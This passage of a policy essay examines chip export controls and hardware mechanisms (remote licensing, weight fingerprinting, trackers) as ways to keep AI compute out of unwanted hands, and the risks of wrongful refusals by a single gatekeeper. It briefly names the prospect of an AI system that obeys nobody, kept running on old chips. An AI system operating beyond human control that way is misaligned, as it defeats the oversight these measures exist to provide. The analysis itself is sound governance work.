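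A second kind of control limits use by requiring a chip to have a new digital licence every few months and making it slow down or stop without one. The holder of the licensing key could then switch off a holdout's machines remotely, which no export rule can do. A third kind keeps records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could later check a developer's account of a training run against a sample of chips. This would help enforce rules on training more than rules on how people use finished models.

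Heim and Egan observed in 2023 that no mechanism existed to change how a chip was used after export, and that hardware controls were still being researched. Since then, progress has mostly been in tracking. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) mentions reports that Washington had hidden trackers in some shipments, and Capital Economics expected the defence bill to include mandatory chip-tracking. A tracker is much easier to build than a licensing system that can resist a well-funded owner with months of physical access to the chip.

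### Other suppliers and older chips

A chokepoint lasts only as long as buyers have no other supplier. China already designs AI chips, and American restrictions give its companies a reason to buy them. If Chinese suppliers can one day make enough to export, a host cut off by Nvidia could buy from them, and the weakest-link problem would return one level up, between two groups of suppliers. The November rule is meant to delay this by making it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories. But the more the United States uses its position, the more customers want an alternative. Chip control works best for refusals that both Washington and Beijing want, such as refusing to run an AI system that obeys nobody, but neither government has yet used it for that purpose.

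Chips already sold are a second limit. The rule covers a change in their use, and a blacklisted host would struggle to get new ones, but its old chips would keep running for years. Controls built into new chips would not affect them. At the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, enough to hold roughly 2.2 million copies of a system with 670 billion weights, at about nine chips per copy. Even if the stock doubled every year, those chips would still make up an eighth of it three years later. Cutting off supply therefore works on large new projects within a year or two, but it may never work against a small holdout that needs only nine old chips.

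### One gatekeeper's mistakes

A chokepoint makes it easier to keep out unwanted customers, but it also makes wrongful refusals more harmful. Suppose each host wrongly refuses a harmless customer with probability w. If n hosts judge independently, all of them refuse the customer with probability wⁿ. With w at 5%, that is about one in three million for five hosts, but 5% for a single gatekeeper that judges as well as the average host. Having many hosts makes it almost certain that some unwanted customer gets in, but also that no harmless one is shut out of the whole market.

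Wrong refusals can be deliberate. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that a few officials could withdraw a model worldwide in a day, for reasons they did not fully disclose. The November rule already excludes some harmless parties because of their location. Chip designers in Israel, an American ally, can't qualify as "authorized" under its manufacturing provisions, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those without prior approval. A Chinese hospital that rents a large cluster to analyse scans faces the same licence requirement as a military contractor. BIS promises to consider applications case by case, but data centre operators in Southeast Asia expect licences to be hard to get.

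The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. Policy could reverse again, as it did between January and May 2025. A government could also use the same power to punish a country in a trade dispute or to protect its own cloud companies from competitors. Chinese developers already fear that Washington will restrict their published models next.

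These dangers would be smaller if the power covered only listed kinds of harm, required reasons and a deadline for each refusal, and needed a second government's consent before a refusal applied worldwide. Requiring that consent would also let more unwanted customers through, since either government could block a refusal, and would slow urgent refusals. Export law currently offers few of these safeguards. The 2018 Act largely exempts the bureau's decisions from the ordinary procedures and court review that apply to American agencies, and the public could comment on the November rule only after it was in force, until 19 January 2027. A customer wrongly refused by one host can try another, but a customer refused through the chips can only ask the same officials to reconsider.
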